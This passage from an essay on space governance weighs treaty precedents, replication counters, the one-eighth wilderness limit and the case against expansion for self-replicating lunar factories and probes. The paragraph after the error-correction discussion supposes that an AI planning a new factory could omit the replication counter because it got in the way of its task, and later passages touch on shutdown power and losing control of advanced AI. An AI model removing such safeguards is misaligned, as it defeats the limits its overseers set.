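The opportunity to reach such an agreement may be shrinking. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, mostly from correspondence with senior international civil servants, that diplomats were discussing a major new space treaty. But the United States sees no need for more binding agreements.

### Antarctica and the seabed

States have twice made rules for mining a place before anyone could mine it commercially. In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention to regulate mining there. Australia and France then refused to sign it, and in 1991 the group adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998 and has held. From 2048, any of the states with voting rights may call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban doesn't expire then, despite what people often say. It stays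 unless a binding system for regulating mining is in place.

Countries have been slower to accept the rules for the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed's minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. The convention also required mining companies to share technology and limited production. Most industrial countries stayed out until a 1994 agreement dropped both rules. The United States has still not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 US law, which would let companies bypass the Authority.

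Haqq-Misra also predicts from this history that spacefaring states will not all accept compulsory sharing of resources, and that new space treaties will not attract enough of these states to matter. The Moon Agreement supports both predictions.

Antarctica's mining ban gives some reason for hope, because a ban is much simpler than a system for sharing. Nobody has to value the minerals, divide the income or run an authority, and a mine is hard to hide. But members gave up very little by agreeing to the ban, since no company was ready to mine there, and it has never been tested against the prospect of profitable mining.

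On this evidence, states have probably missed the best time to agree to ban mining on the Moon. Companies already plan to mine there, and governments have passed laws to encourage them, so the Moon now looks more like the seabed. Travel to other stars looks more like Antarctica in 1991, because no company has a business to lose. A rule against sending self-replicating probes out of the solar system without international consent may therefore be easier to agree on than a limit on mining lunar ice. Current law lets states explore space without permission, so the rule would need a new agreement, which would bind only the states that joined.

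### The danger of locking in bad rules

Rules written early could also be bad and hard to change. The Outer Space Treaty has not been amended in nearly 60 years, and its gaps remain, including the lack of a definition of "the appropriate State". A treaty written today might require a person to approve every important decision, which would be unworkable on a distant asteroid. Or it might divide the Moon among the countries that can reach it now, leaving most countries with nothing.

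AI could make such mistakes harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that future technology might let states make agreements that last indefinitely, even if every party came to regret them. That warning also applies to their own proposal, because nobody could correct an agreement that the leader cannot escape.

Having no rules could have equally permanent effects. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which many small self-replicating probes, launched within a short time, settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever launched the probes would choose the values and institutions they carried, perhaps for billions of years. A state that waits for better information before regulating such a launch might act only after the probes have left.

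States can lift a moratorium that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot put an asteroid back together or recall a probe that is ten light years away. This favours temporary limits over permanent shares. A limit that ended after, say, fifteen years unless states renewed it would avoid most of the lock-in problem, but a leading state could block renewal just when the limit started to matter. Under the Madrid Protocol, the ban on Antarctic mining stays in place until states agree on an alternative, which prevents this but makes a mistaken ban harder to undo. States have to choose between the risk that a limit ends too early and the risk that it lasts too long. For self-replicating machines, ending too early seems worse because the harm is irreversible.

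### Limits built into the machines

A different approach is to limit the machines themselves. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) gives the most detailed design, which is borrowed from biology. In most human cells, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, called telomeres, get a little shorter with each division. When they become too short, usually after about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing.

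Ellery would store a machine's blueprint in magnetic core memory, an old technology that resists radiation and that a factory could make from lunar materials. The memory would have a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted generation. Before making a copy, the machine would physically remove one cell from its own tail, and the copy would receive the shortened tail. When no cells were left, copying would stop. The parent's tail has to shorten too, or the original machine could keep starting new lines of copies forever.

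If each machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

If each machine makes two copies per generation, there are about 1.6 million machines after 13 generations. With one copy each, reaching that number takes between 20 and 21 generations. In the factory case, each factory makes one copy a year, so a tail of ten cells would stop the system at 1,024 factories. A regulator could therefore have a licence's limit built into hardware that inspectors could check before launch.

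Ellery acknowledges that the main weakness of his proposal is the second counter, which a machine making more than one copy per generation needs to give both copies the same tail. If that counter failed, copying could run out of control, like cancer. He therefore adds a dormant computer virus that would rewrite a machine's neural networks to make them useless if the machine began a third copy in one generation.

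Other critics fear that copying errors will accumulate until some machine loses its limit on replication. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), engineers can make copying almost perfect. Computers already copy vast amounts of data with a negligible rate of undetected errors, and exploring the whole galaxy would take only about 100 billion replications, far fewer than the number of cell divisions in living things. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* recommends combining error correction with a limit on generations, and notes that biological extinctions show that replication can end.

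These replies deal with random errors. They do not help if the original software has a flaw, because perfect copying would reproduce the flaw in every factory. They also do not help if the software can redesign the factory. Ellery's counter is good protection against accidents, but a general-purpose AI planning a new plant could leave it out, either because its owner told it to or because the counter got in the way of its task.

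*To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes other safeguards that would make such a decision harder to carry out. The machines would depend on scarce materials, including tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, from a site at the lunar south pole, so whoever controlled the site could stop replication. The machines also could not learn from experience or transmit to one another. These last two rules would make an AI-run factory much less useful if it had to solve unexpected problems, so a company would probably resist them.

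Nanotechnology researchers faced the same problem earlier. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) sets out voluntary rules that grew out of a 1999 workshop. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, and its partner, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, sponsored the workshop. The rules concern molecular machines, but the engineering ideas also apply to lunar factories. In a "broadcast architecture", a machine holds no instructions of its own and works only while it receives encrypted ones. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs a substance it cannot find in its surroundings. The guidelines advise against designs that can evolve or survive mutation. A draft from 2000 also said that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

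A factory supplied from Earth already has a vitamin architecture, because it cannot make its own chips. A self-sufficient factory is close to what the 2000 draft would have prohibited. A government could write this difference into law by letting factories copy everything except their processors. The company would object that shipping chips is expensive and that the project's purpose is to make them on the Moon. Shipping them would be expensive, but it would give other states a way to stop the system. Controlling factories through broadcast instructions would work nearly as well on the Moon, but hardly at all at another star.

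In the guidelines, Jacobstein also argues against strict rules, warning that people will ignore guidelines that seem too restrictive and that countries that follow them could fall behind those that don't. His model is the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers followed voluntarily. Those scientists shared professional norms and mostly worked in the open, and it is less clear that competing space companies would follow voluntary guidelines.

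The Foresight Institute's article *Self-replicating machines and risk* also calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run away or fall into the wrong hands. This criticism is fair for a rule that treated Earth-supplied and self-sufficient factories alike. Rules should therefore be based first on what a machine needs from people, and then on how fast it can copy itself.

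### Leaving seven-eighths of the solar system as wilderness

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials. The rest would stay as wilderness, though people could still visit and study it. The limit would apply regardless of the kind of machine used.

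Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Milligan, a philosopher, chose the fraction because of how doubling works. Something that has used one-eighth of a supply needs only three more doublings to exhaust it:

1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 1

People are bad at judging exponential growth and tend not to notice a limit until it is close. If the space economy grew by 3.5 percent a year, about as fast as iron use has grown since the Industrial Revolution, it would double every 20 years. Elvis and Milligan estimate that it would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years, and that people would then have 60 years to stop growing. They rejected a stricter limit of one-sixteenth or one-thirty-second because predictions over more doublings are less reliable. Over a century, growth of 3 percent a year multiplies an economy by 19, and growth of 3.5 percent multiplies it by 31.

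Their strongest reply to the charge that the limit asks too much is that one-eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's iron ore reserves. But if factories doubled every year, a system that began with 100 tonnes and used only iron would pass the one-eighth mark after about 50 years and use up the rest in three more. If doubling took eleven years, as it might with the poor productivity described earlier, the system would reach the mark after about 550 years and use up the rest in another 33. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material, but that would add little more than three doublings.

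On the Moon, the limit would apply much sooner. The factory would occupy one-eighth of the best sites early in its eleventh year, and all of them three years later. The UN working group on space resources began work in 2022 and hopes for consensus in 2027, so talks that began only when the factory reached one-eighth would probably finish too late. States would have to agree in advance on what happens at that point.

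Measuring an eighth is a practical difficulty. Elvis and Milligan would use surface area for planets and large moons, and mass for asteroids. Each sector would have a default limit of one-eighth, but lighter use in one place could offset heavier use in a comparable place. Material from a special object such as Ceres might count double. They admit that companies can abuse such systems, as has happened with carbon trading, but argue that an imperfect system is better than none. States would also have to know what the solar system contains. At the recent rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of its nearly 200 round worlds once would take around 130 years.

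The proposal's larger gap is that it limits humanity as a whole without dividing the eighth between countries. In the factory case, one company could use the entire allowance for the best lunar sites in a little over ten years. Everyone else would then have to give up their plans or break the limit. A workable version would need to give each state a share, which would bring back the arguments over fairness that sank the Moon Agreement.

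Elvis and Milligan allow one exception to their limit, which could lapse if people developed a reliable way to move from exponential growth to a steady state whenever they chose. Ellery's counter would meet this condition if it dependably stopped every machine. States would then have less need of the limit, provided engineers could prove that the counter works.

Some writers want to protect nature in space for its own sake. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes several proposals, modeled on the Antarctic Treaty or the American Wilderness Act of 1964, to leave celestial bodies as intact as possible. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed planetary parks on Mars, in which nobody could leave waste or land an uncrewed spacecraft. Such a park would keep the factory's copies out of a particular valley or volcano but would not slow their growth elsewhere.

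### The case against large-scale expansion

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest argument for restraint in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). He thinks large-scale expansion would make catastrophe more likely. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settlements on other worlds would grow apart from Earth politically and perhaps biologically, and could become enemies. Governments might also lose control of dangerous technologies developed far from any regulator, including advanced AI. He supports satellites and science that serve people on Earth, and wants arms control to come before any expansion.

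The usual case for settling space begins with survival. 80,000 Hours argues that a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere could help humanity recover from a disaster on Earth, and that growth could continue in space for centuries longer than on Earth. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while other stars will last far longer. But 80,000 Hours also accepts much of Deudney's worry, since it says conflict might make life beyond Earth bad overall.

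*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues for expansion without settlers. Small machines would carry archives, genomes and scientific knowledge to other stars as a form of insurance. They would multiply slowly, each making only two or three others, and their builders would keep the power to shut down every one. The paper offers this plan as an answer to the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that no intelligent species would release unrestrained self-replicating probes. But a shutdown order would reach a distant star far too late, so the builders would have real power over probes within the solar system and little beyond it.

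Restraint also needs almost everyone's cooperation. If one country expands while the others hold back, it could gain a lead that they cannot close. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an established industry in space would have an advantage over rivals, who would still have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity. Deudney's side can reply that very few countries can launch heavy cargo, so restraint needs fewer signatories than a climate agreement does. That is true today, but those countries also expect to gain the most from expanding.

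Deudney's argument is much stronger against a self-replicating probe that nobody can recall than against a lunar factory that makes solar cells, needs chips from Earth and stops when told to. A mistake with the probe would be permanent, whereas the factory would add only modestly to existing dangers. Someone who rejects his general conclusion can still accept that such probes should need wide international consent.

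### How the proposals compare

Haqq-Misra proposes comparing models of space governance by whether they fit the Outer Space Treaty, fit the lessons of history, and respect three hard constraints. These constraints are technical capability, political feasibility (a plausible path from today's politics to the proposed system) and long-term sustainability (keeping consumption within what the environment can support). He designed the criteria for missions to other stars, and a model does not have to meet all of them. The table applies the three hard constraints to the proposals.

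| Proposal | Technical capability | Political feasibility | Long-term sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN guidelines on AI | High | Good, because they bind nobody | Weak; no limit on copies |
| Interplanetary regulator | Fair; tracking is incomplete | Fair for collisions, poor for mining | Covers impacts and contamination, not depletion |
| Agreement with a trigger | Depends on a trigger that states can measure | Fair before anyone leads, poor afterwards | Good if the leader complies |
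| Counter on copying | Untested | Good; one state can require it | Good until a counter fails or someone removes it |
| Ban on making chips in space | High | Fair; companies will want to end their dependence | Good while suppliers are willing to refuse |
| One-eighth limit | Needs a survey of the solar system | Poor | Strong |
| No large-scale expansion | High | Very poor | Strong |

The proposals that would restrain growth most tend to have the least political support. Limits on the machines are a partial exception because they need no treaty. State A could write a ten-cell counter and a ban on local chipmaking into the company's licence, and the counter alone would keep the factory to just under one-eighth of the best lunar sites. State B could demand the same conditions before allowing the launch, even if the company's own government had set none. Neither approach would restrain a country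 that licensed and launched its own factories and wanted them to grow.
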